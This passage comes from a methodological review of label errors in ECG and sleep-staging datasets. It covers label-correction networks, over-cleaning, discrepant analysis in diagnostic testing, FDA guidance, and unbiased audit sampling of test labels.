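The team also found that choosing the 100 examples at random, with every class represented, worked better across the tasks than choosing those on which the network was most uncertain. Choosing those with the lowest maximum probability worked poorly. A network that trains on only 100 examples needs typical ones, and the most uncertain examples tend to be odd or ambiguous. Flagging can therefore work well for finding errors in an archive but poorly for choosing training examples.

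In a further test, ten simulated annotators agreed with one another only moderately (kappa about 0.53), yet accuracy fell by only 1.1 points on sleep stages and 2.6 on heart rhythms. Real disagreement may lower accuracy more, because real scorers' disagreements are concentrated in stages such as N1, whereas the simulated errors did not depend on the recording.

### Networks that correct their own labels

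Gallego Vázquez, Breuss and colleagues (2022), in *Label noise and self-learning label correction in cardiac abnormalities classification*, did not involve an expert during training. They trained a network to recognise 30 classes, using about 88,000 twelve-lead ECGs that PhysioNet had assembled from six sources for its 2021 Challenge.

After two passes through the training data, the program chooses 16 prototype ECGs for each class. Each prototype resembles many other ECGs with the same label, but the prototypes are not too similar to one another. The program then compares every training ECG with the prototypes, using the features the network has learned. If an ECG's similarity to a class is above 0.9 (the maximum is 1), that class becomes its corrected label. Otherwise, the original label stays. The network learns from the original and corrected labels with equal weight, and the program repeats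 the correction on every pass.

The program changed the labels of 13% of the training ECGs. This did not improve the Challenge score, which gives partial credit for less harmful misdiagnoses. The score was about 0.73 without correction and about 0.01 lower with it. When the team deliberately swapped normal and abnormal labels, correction helped if at least 20% of the labels were wrong. The gain was about 3% at the highest error rates.

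Three cardiologists then reviewed 50 randomly chosen ECGs whose labels had been changed. For each ECG, they saw the original and corrected labels in random order and could also choose "neither". The team did not compare this format with any other. The shares below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Cardiologist | Chose the original label | Chose the program's label | Chose neither |
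|---|---|---|---|
| First | 48% | 38% | 14% |
| Second | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| Third | 48% | 46% | 6% |

On average, the reviewers preferred the original label in 43% of cases and the program's in 39%. The program was good at finding doubtful labels, but it spoiled about as many acceptable labels as it repaired. The Belfast reviewers accepted far more of their model's labels, but they saw only the cases it had flagged as most suspicious.

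Many of the changed ECGs were probably ambiguous. All three cardiologists agreed that the original label was wrong in 17 of the 50 and right in 12, and they disagreed on the other 21. These counts imply a kappa of about 0.43 on whether the original label was wrong, although Gallego Vázquez and colleagues report 0.88 for the cardiologists' agreement.

Some corrections exposed faults in the sources. The cardiologists judged that all five sampled ECGs labelled "abnormal Q wave", a possible sign of an old infarct, were mislabelled. Most of the new fibrillation labels went to ECGs from Ningbo, the only source with no fibrillation label, so some of its flutter ECGs may actually show fibrillation. If so, some of the labels that Saeed and colleagues treated as expert truth were wrong, because they also used the Ningbo collection.

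In their Chalmers University of Technology master's thesis, *Mitigating Label Noise in ECG Data*, Manouras and Pediaditis (2025) tried a similar correction method on PTB-XL with label errors added on purpose. With 40% of the labels replaced at random, the method raised AUROC for telling one class from the others from 0.74 to 0.86.

Manouras and Pediaditis then tested the method on 284,161 ECGs from Akershus University Hospital in Norway, with labels of "normal" or "abnormal" derived from diagnosis codes. AUROC was 0.80 both with and without label correction. The program had changed 26.8% of the normal labels to abnormal and fewer than 1% of the abnormal labels to normal. No cardiologist checked the changes. Manouras and Pediaditis suggest that errors in the test labels may have hidden a gain. The Akershus labels may also contain errors the method cannot fix, because a diagnosis code describes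 the patient, whose ECG may still look normal.

### Over-cleaning

Removing suspicious labels avoids the risk of replacing them with wrong ones, but it can also discard useful training examples. *LLM-Assisted Label Noise Correction for EEG-Based Sleep Stage Classification* reports both a gain and a loss from retraining a sleep-staging network from scratch after deleting the low-confidence epochs that a language model had flagged as suspicious.

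| Confidence below which the language model judged an epoch | Epochs judged | Epochs removed | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0 | 0 | 81.8% |
| 0.5 | 22,689 | 10,478 (1.4%) | 84.6% |
| 0.7 | 118,816 | 43,942 (5.8%) | 80.5% |

At the lower threshold, F1 for stage R rose by 10.6 points, while F1 for N1 fell slightly. At the higher threshold, the network performed worse than it did without cleaning. The network's average confidence was 0.71 on N1 and between 0.85 and 0.92 on the other stages, so a threshold of 0.7 affects N1 more than any other stage.

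Suppose a training set has 1,000 N1 epochs, of which 300 are difficult and 60 of those are mislabelled. Deleting all 300 removes 240 correct labels along with the 60 wrong ones. The network then learns N1 from the 700 clear examples, but the recordings it has to score still contain difficult epochs.

Some of the language model's verdicts look wrong, and no person checked the deletions. The model rejected almost all the low-confidence R epochs, and 74.5% of its reasons for suspicion across all stages mentioned slow brain waves. But the researchers point out that the participants wore the equipment at home for long periods, which raised the measured strength of slow waves in every stage. Slow activity in an R epoch may therefore reflect the recording conditions rather than a wrong label.

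The procedure also misses the clearest errors. It selects epochs by the network's highest probability, regardless of whether that stage matches the label. If an epoch is labelled N1 and the network gives N2 a probability of 0.95, the epoch is never sent to the language model. The network was also trained on the labels it was assessing, so it may have memorised some of the mistakes.

The gain of 2.8 points is large for deleting 1.4% of the data. The researchers did not try deleting the same number of low-confidence epochs without the language model, which would have shown whether its judgement mattered. They also evaluated the network against single-scorer labels, the kind they considered unreliable in training.

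Manouras and Pediaditis found a more severe case of over-cleaning with a method called stochastic co-teaching. Two networks train side by side, and each chooses which records the other learns from. A network leaves out a record if the probability it gives the record's label is below a threshold. The threshold varies at random around an average of 0.94, so a network would usually reject a record at 0.90. Even with no errors added, the method left out 19% of the training records. On PTB-XL, AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.82. On a larger sample of the Brazilian telehealth ECGs, the same share of rejections lowered it only from 0.93 to 0.92. They think AUROC fell more on PTB-XL because strict rejection can remove almost every example of a class from a smaller collection.

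### Keeping the disagreement in the labels

When several people have scored the same recording, a team can train a network on the share of votes each label received instead of on a single label. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network's probabilities match those shares, so the network learns to make less confident predictions where scorers differ. The software that Bakker and colleagues tested seems to have learned this.

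Most ECG archives do not store individual votes. Partial label learning trains a network on records that each have a list of possible labels, and the network learns which of them fit. *Investigating ECG Diagnosis with Ambiguous Labels using Partial Label Learning* (2025) adapted nine such methods to ECGs and tested them on PTB-XL and another public collection. The researchers created the ambiguity themselves, for example by adding diagnoses that cardiologists consider similar or that lead to related treatment. The methods differed substantially in how well they tolerated the ambiguity.

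*Personalized Scorer Modeling* combines the votes of all five scorers of the Dreem recordings into one label per epoch. For each scorer, the researchers train a program to predict that person's labels from measurements of the EEG and chin muscle tone. How well the program predicts each label determines how much the scorer's votes for it count. If it predicts a scorer's N2 labels well and N1 labels badly, that scorer's vote for N1 counts for little and partly supports other stages.

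In an invented example, each N1 vote adds 0.40 to N1 and 0.35 to N2, while each N2 vote adds 0.05 to N1 and 0.85 to N2. Three votes for N1 and two for N2 then give:

- N1: 3 × 0.40 + 2 × 0.05 = 1.30
- N2: 3 × 0.35 + 2 × 0.85 = 2.75

The final label is N2, although most scorers chose N1. The table compares the new labels with those of the scorer who agreed most with the majority, and with the combined labels that come with the dataset.

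| Labels used for training and testing | Accuracy, healthy sleepers | Accuracy, sleep apnoea | F1 for N1, healthy sleepers | F1 for N1, sleep apnoea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single scorer | 83.6% | 83.7% | 30.3% | 0.1% |
| Dataset's combined labels | 85.0% | 84.5% | 34.3% | 14.1% |
| Labels weighted by scorer and stage | 86.1% | 86.0% | 31.9% | 6.5% |

Accuracy rises by one or two points, but the researchers appear to have tested each version of the classifier against its own set of labels. The weights favour labels that a program can predict from the EEG and muscle measurements, and the final classifier uses the same measurements, so its accuracy would probably rise even if the new labels were no closer to the truth. The researchers acknowledge that the weights don't prove clinically that one scorer is right and another wrong. N1 was harder to recognise with the new labels than with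 the dataset's own.

### Test labels that nobody re-read

If a team cleans only the training labels, a better model can get a lower test score. Suppose a test set has 1,000 ECGs, including 100 flutters that the archive labels as fibrillation. The other 900 labels are correct, and two models each match 850 of them. The model trained on the archive's uncorrected labels calls 60 of the flutters fibrillation and 40 flutter, while the model trained on cleaned labels calls 10 fibrillation and 90 flutter. Measured against the archive's labels, the first model scores 91% and the second 86%, although the first is actually right on 89% of the ECGs and the second on 94%.

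| | Model trained on uncorrected labels | Model trained on cleaned labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the stored test labels | 91% | 86% |
| Accuracy on the true rhythms | 89% | 94% |

Gallego Vázquez and colleagues make this argument about their own results and call the comparison between their two models unfair. They therefore repeated the experiment on images of handwritten digits, which have reliable test labels. Correcting the training labels made little difference when up to 25% of them were wrong. When 30% were wrong in a consistent direction, correcting them raised accuracy from 92% to 97%.

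A higher score on test labels that nobody has re-read may mean that the model recognises the signals better, or that it better reproduces the habits and mistakes of whoever labelled the test set. Cleaning that discards unusual readings could cause the second, because the remaining labels reflect the scorer's habits more consistently.

Having an expert re-read even part of the test set can show whether a network is more accurate than its training labels. In *Robustness of Residual Network in Predicting PR Interval Trained using Noisy Labels*, Cao, Ghanbari and colleagues trained a network to measure the PR interval on ECGs from routine care, with labels that included some uncorrected machine errors. A heart-rhythm specialist then measured a sample of the intervals without seeing the earlier values. The network was more accurate than the labels it had learned from, so scoring it against those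 labels would have counted many of its improvements as errors. The result also shows that a network can overcome some faulty labels without any cleaning.

*Rethinking PPG-based Sleep Staging* (2026) took a similar approach for sleep recorded with an optical pulse sensor, the kind found in smartwatches. Software labeled the main collection, and three sleep physicians independently scored a separate set of 50 recordings without seeing the software's output. Before they resolved their larger disagreements, their agreement (kappa) was 0.89 with four sleep stages and 0.84 with five. With four stages, the software agreed with their final labels nearly as well as they had agreed with one another. If each recording covers a full night and takes the usual 1.5 to 2 hours to score, the three physicians needed about 225 to 300 hours in total.

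## Scoring a model on labels it helped to correct

Re-reading part of a test set gives a fairer score only if the model under test does not influence which records are re-read. De Guio and colleagues had cardiologists settle the disagreements between their atrial fibrillation software and the stored labels, then scored the software again. Its accuracy rose slightly. A score recalculated this way cannot fall, because each disagreement either becomes an agreement or remains a disagreement.

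Medical laboratories call this procedure discrepant analysis. In the 1990s they argued over it for years because of new tests for chlamydia.

### The chlamydia dispute

Laboratories used to diagnose chlamydia, a common sexually transmitted infection, by growing the bacterium from a swab. This method, called culture, misses many infections because the bacteria often die before they can grow. Newer tests copied the bacterium's DNA until there was enough to detect. They found infections that culture had missed, but each of these counted as a false alarm when the tests were scored against culture.

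To avoid penalising the new tests, evaluators used a third test, the resolver, on specimens where the new test and culture disagreed. If the resolver contradicted the culture result, they changed the culture result to match. They then used the revised culture results to calculate the new test's sensitivity (the share of infected people it detects) and specificity (the share of uninfected people who test negative).

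Alula Hadgu, a statistician at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, argued in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* (1996) that the resulting estimates are too high, even if the resolver is perfect.

For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 women are infected. Culture detects 70 of them and never gives a false alarm. The new test detects 90 and gives a false alarm for 9 of the 900 uninfected women. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, the new test finds 27 of the 30 infections that culture missed. A perfect resolver confirms the 27, but nobody re-tests the other three, so they count as uninfected. The new test appears to have found 90 of 97 infections instead of 90 of 100.

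| How the new test is scored | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 90.0% | 99.0% |
| Against culture | 90.0% | 96.1% |
| After a perfect resolver re-tests the disagreements | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| The same, if culture also misses 8 of the 10 infections the new test misses | 97.8% | 99.0% |

Chernesky, Sellors and Mahony (1998), in *Bias in the evaluation of DNA‐amplification tests for detecting Chlamydia trachomatis*, replied to a longer critique that Hadgu had published the year before. Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, reports one defence of the practice, which is that discrepant analysis usually gives a less biased specificity than culture does, with little bias left over. Hadgu disputed this.

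In the example, the defenders are right about specificity. It is nearly 3 points too low when measured against culture and correct after re-testing. But that depends on a perfect resolver. If the resolver is another DNA test and repeats six of the new test's nine false alarms, perhaps because the specimen is contaminated, specificity appears to be 99.7%. The new test then seems to give a third as many false alarms as it really does.

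Other researchers, including Lipman and Astles (1998) in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, studied the size of the bias. In the example, the overestimate of sensitivity grows from 2.8 to 7.8 points when the two tests tend to miss the same infections. The tests probably do, because any test has difficulty detecting an infection in a specimen with very few bacteria.

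Statisticians have largely sided with Hadgu. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (2019), a systematic review of ways to evaluate a test when no perfect standard exists, notes that experts typically advise against discrepant analysis because its estimates are biased. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* (2024) uses it as an example of how evaluators introduce bias. *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests (NAATs)* (2019) warns that, because of this bias, studies may have overestimated how well vaginal swabs detect chlamydia and gonorrhoea.

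The practice continues nonetheless. *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test* (2022) compared two DNA tests in Chinese hospitals and used sequencing to resolve their disagreements. For chlamydia in urine, the tests disagreed on 11 samples, and sequencing supported Xpert on three. The study reports a sensitivity of 100.0% for Xpert "after discrepant resolution". Because only samples with conflicting results were sequenced, an infection that both tests missed could not have lowered that figure.

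### The FDA's 2007 guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews diagnostic tests before companies can sell them, brought together four of its expert panels in February 1998 to discuss discrepant results. The resulting nonbinding guidance, *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), recommends that companies not use results altered by discrepant resolution to estimate sensitivity, specificity or agreement.

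The guidance gives an example with 220 people. A new test and an older one agree on 211 of them, or 95.9%. A perfect resolver re-tests the other nine and finds that the new test was right on eight. The new test then matches the revised results for 219 people, or 99.5%. But both tests were wrong on seven of the 211 people on whom they agreed, so the new test is correct for only 212 of the 220, or 96.4%.

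The error in sensitivity is larger. On the revised results, the new test appears to detect 45 of 46 people with the condition (97.8%), but it actually detects 44 of 51 (86.3%). The older test also missed six of the seven people the new test missed.

The FDA also points out that settling disagreements by coin flip would raise the apparent agreement. About half of the nine disagreements would be settled in the new test's favour, so agreement would rise to about 98% on average.

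If the resolver is reliable, re-testing the disagreements can still show which of the two tests is right more often, although not by how much. The FDA recommends reporting the original results unchanged and any re-tests separately. For example, *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* (2023) reports the findings of additional tests on discordant samples from infected joints, but bases the panel's accuracy on the unresolved results.

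### The same bias in 1,000 ECGs

A stored ECG label corresponds to the culture result, the model to the new test, and the expert who re-reads flagged records to the resolver. Suppose 1,000 ECGs are each labelled "atrial fibrillation" or "no atrial fibrillation". The person who labelled them and the model each got 60 wrong, including 30 that both got wrong.

| | Stored label right | Stored label wrong |
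|---|---|---|
| Model right | 910 | 30 |
| Model wrong | 30 | 30 |

With only two possible labels, the model and the stored label agree whenever both are wrong, so they agree on 940 records and disagree on 60. An expert who makes no mistakes re-reads the 60, corrects the 30 wrong labels among them and leaves the other 30 unchanged. Label accuracy rises from 94% to 97%.

The model now disagrees with the corrected labels on only 30 records, so it scores 97%, although its true accuracy is still 94%. Its score before the review was also 94%, which matched its true accuracy only by coincidence, because the 30 wrong labels that counted against it offset the 30 shared errors that counted in its favour.

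If the expert makes no mistakes, the model's score exceeds its true accuracy by the share of records on which the model and the label agree on a wrong answer. These records are also the errors that remain in the archive after review. In the table, the labeller and the model each make 60 errors, and only the number of errors they share varies.

| Shared errors | Records flagged | Label accuracy after review | Model's score after review | Model's true accuracy |
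|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 100% | 94% | 94% |
| 4 | 112 | 99.6% | 94.4% | 94% |
| 30 | 60 | 97% | 97% | 94% |
| 60 | 0 | 94% | 100% | 94% |

If the mistakes were independent, about four would be shared (6% of 60), and the bias would hardly matter. A model trained on the same reader's labels, or on other labels that tend to confuse flutter with fibrillation in the same way, will share many more. In the extreme case, the model copies all of the labeller's mistakes, nobody reviews any labels, and the model gets a perfect score.

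A rising score is also weak evidence that the review was good. If coin flips decided the 60 disagreements, the model would score about 97%, the same as with a perfect expert, but label accuracy would stay at about 94%. Suppose instead that the expert is anchored by seeing the model's label and wrongly accepts it on 9 of the 30 records where the stored label was right, about the rate at which the cardiology fellows in Brno accepted wrong proposals. Label accuracy after review would be 96.1% instead of 97%, while the model's score would rise to 97.9%.

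Scoring a model on labels it helped to correct can also distort rankings. Suppose a second model also errs on 60 records but had no part in the review, and 10 of its errors fall on the 30 records whose labels are still wrong. It disagrees with the corrected labels on 50 records where it is wrong and on 20 where it is right, so it scores 93%. The two models are equally accurate, but the one that chose the records for review appears to be 4 points better. The top ten programs in the 2017 Challenge may have had a similar advantage.

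Simulated reviews of sleep staging do not have this problem as long as researchers present the result as the quality of the corrected labels. The problem arises if someone then scores the sleep-staging program on those labels.

### Re-reading some of the records that nobody flagged

An audit sample can be used to estimate the unknown number of wrong records among the 940 agreed ones. The FDA's 2007 guidance describes applying the reference standard to every disagreement and to a random sample of the agreements.

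Suppose the expert re-reads 200 of the 940, chosen at random. About 3% of the agreed records are wrong (30 of 940), so the expert should find about six errors. On the 60 flagged records, which the expert read in full, the model was right on 30. The two groups must be weighted by their size in the collection:

estimated accuracy = (940 / 1,000) × (194 / 200) + (60 / 1,000) × (30 / 60) = 0.912 + 0.030 = 94.2%

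The weights matter because difficult records are heavily over-represented among the 260 the expert read. If the team pooled those records without weights, the model's accuracy would be 86% (224 of 260). The FDA warns that simple formulas give biased estimates for this design.

The same sample can also be used to estimate the accuracy of the labels. Six errors in 200 imply about 28 in the 940, so the corrected archive would be about 97.2% accurate. Doggart and colleagues' estimate of the error rate in PTB-XL does not include errors estimated from a sample like this.

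The uncertainty comes from the 200 sampled records, because the expert read all the flagged ones. The usual 95% margin of error is:

0.94 × 1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 200) = 0.022

This gives a range of about 92.0% to 96.4%. The formula is unreliable with only six errors. The Wilson score interval, which is more reliable for small counts, runs from about 91.0% to 95.7%. Both ranges exclude the inflated score of 97%.

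Halving the margin would take about four times as many audit readings, so a team has to decide how precise it needs to be. If the expert found no errors in the 200, the true rate among the agreed records could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 14 records.

A team could instead ignore the flags and re-read 260 records chosen at random from the whole collection. This would also give an unbiased estimate, but with a margin of about 2.9 points, compared with 2.2 when the expert reads the 60 flagged records and 200 others. It would find only about 16 wrong labels instead of 36. Most of the combined design's advantage is in the labels it repairs.

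### Errors in the audit itself

The calculation assumes that the auditor is always right. Suppose the auditor makes mistakes on 6% of records, as the original labeller did. The auditor would then wrongly reject about 12 of the 194 correct labels in the sample. With the real errors included, the audit would seem to find about 17 wrong labels, and the estimate of the model's accuracy would fall to about 89%.

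A second reader could settle those 17 cases with little extra work. But this again re-checks only disagreements, so it misses any record on which the auditor repeats the shared mistake. If the auditor's mistakes are independent of the others, the sample should contain fewer than one such record on average. There will be more if the signal itself is misleading, as when flutter looks like fibrillation in a single lead. A simultaneous twelve-lead ECG would then help more than another reader.

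The auditor must also read each signal without seeing its label or the model's output, because seeing them could lead the auditor to accept the shared errors that the audit is meant to find. If the auditor accepted a third of those errors, the audit would find four instead of six, and the estimate would rise to about 95%.

The FDA's formulas assume one sample per patient, but a night's sleep recording contains hundreds of epochs from the same person, and a scorer or program that mislabels one epoch often mislabels the next. Two hundred epochs from two nights therefore give much less information about a collection than the same number from two hundred nights. An audit should spread its epochs over as many patients as possible and calculate the margin of error from the variation between patients.

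### Statistical corrections without more readings

Some methods try to avoid the extra readings. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* lists seven that correct a test's estimated accuracy when the error rate of the imperfect standard is already known. The simplest assumes that the test and the standard make mistakes independently.

Assuming that the model's mistakes are independent of the labeller's would give a badly wrong result for the 1,000 ECGs. The labels are 94% accurate, and the model agrees with them 94% of the time. A perfect model would also agree with them 94% of the time, since the other 6% are wrong, so the correction would estimate the model's accuracy at 100%.

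Other methods estimate the truth and the error rates together from several imperfect tests. The FDA cautions that such models can fit the same data equally well but give very different estimates of accuracy. It recommends reporting results under several sets of assumptions. For signal labels, each set would have to assume how often models and readers are both wrong about the same signal, which an audit sample measures directly.

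### What the FDA asks of AI devices

FDA's most detailed recommendations for software that reads signals are in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft from January 2025. In July 2026 the FDA's website still marked it as a draft and not for implementation. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027, so a final version may follow.

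The draft defines a reference standard as the best available representation of the truth for each patient or record. If clinicians' readings supply it, the FDA wants the developer to describe:

- the grading protocol and the information the clinicians received;
- how many clinicians took part, their qualifications and how the developer blinded them;
- how the developer combined or adjudicated their readings;
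- how much they varied, both between clinicians and when one clinician read the same case again;
- the remaining uncertainty in the standard, and what happened to cases with an unclear or missing result.

It also recommends that annotators work without knowing one another's decisions, and asks for a plan for dealing with incorrect annotations. The published accounts of how experts reviewed the labels in PTB-XL and the 2017 Challenge are both missing some of these details.

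Under the draft, developers may clean training data by removing incorrect records, but should process test data only in ways that match what the device will encounter in use. They should also describe how they kept the test data away from the people and processes that built the model. A team that used its own model's disagreements to correct the test labels would find it hard to meet that expectation, but correcting training labels this way would not cause the problem if the team kept the test set separate.

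The 2007 guidance is stricter on one point, because its definition of a reference standard excludes any use of the result of the test under evaluation. If the model's output determined which labels were re-read, the corrected labels no longer meet that definition, even if each reading was blind.

### Two independent checks from 2026

Nakano, Okayama and colleagues (2026), in *R-R Interval Histogram-Based Deep Learning for 3-Class Atrial Fibrillation Screening*, checked their labels without using their model to choose which records to check. At the University of Osaka Hospital, 117 patients had worn a shirt or belt with built-in electrodes, which recorded 2,850 hours of single-lead ECG. One cardiologist had labelled each ten-second segment as fibrillation, no fibrillation or noise.

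The team drew 150 segments at random, 50 from each class. The original cardiologist read them again, and so did a second cardiologist.

| Reader | Agreement with the original labels | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Original cardiologist, second reading | 94.0% | 0.91 |
| Another cardiologist | 96.7% | 0.95 |

The original cardiologist disagreed with the earlier labels on nine segments, and the colleague on five. With so few segments, the difference between the two readers may be due to chance. Nakano and colleagues do not say whether the readers could see the earlier labels. If they could, anchoring may have raised both readers' agreement with those labels.

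The team kept the original labels for training and testing regardless of what the re-reading showed, so the check could not favour the model. The check measures the quality of the labels, but its results still need careful interpretation. Noise made up a third of the sample but only 24% of the recordings, so an error rate for the whole collection would have to weight each class by its size. The team had also excluded patients with documented atrial flutter, the rhythm behind most of the errors in the PTB-XL audit, which probably made the remaining labels easier to agree on.

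The check does not reveal the model's true accuracy either. In cross-validation the model matched the labels on 96.6% of three-minute windows and disagreed on 3.4%. If roughly 3.3% of the labels are wrong, the model's true error rate could be anywhere from almost zero, if nearly all the disagreements are label errors, to nearly 7%, if the disagreements are all the model's own errors and it also repeats every wrong label. These figures are approximate because the cardiologists re-read short segments and the model classified longer windows. Comparing the model's output with the new readings of the same 150 segments would have narrowed the range.

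*Rethinking PPG-based Sleep Staging* includes a more demanding check, in which three physicians scored 50 pulse-sensor recordings without seeing the software's labels. They scored the recordings in full, so they could find errors anywhere, and the results needed no weighting between flagged and unflagged epochs. The recordings were also not used to train or choose the models.

The software uses ordinary 30-second sleep labels to infer a label for every second, so that it can locate changes of stage. With four sleep stages, its kappa with the physicians' agreed labels was 0.81, compared with 0.89 between the physicians. With five stages, the figures were 0.72 and 0.84. Separating N1 from N2 therefore lowered the software's kappa more than the physicians', which suggests that ambiguity explains only part of its difficulty with that distinction. On average, the software placed stage changes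 4.2 seconds from where the physicians did, and the physicians differed from one another by 3.8 seconds.

These results do not directly measure the labels that the researchers went on to use, which came from a different collection, a study of 2,108 older American adults. Physicians did not re-read a sample of those labels. The researchers trained six models with the help of the software's per-second labels, then scored them on the collection's original 30-second labels. The software had not altered these test labels, so it could not have raised the scores by changing the reference standard. Accuracy rose by 3.7 to 5.7 points compared with training on the original labels alone. For the timing of stage changes, the per-second labels had to serve as the reference standard, and the researchers acknowledge that those scores measure agreement with the software's labels.
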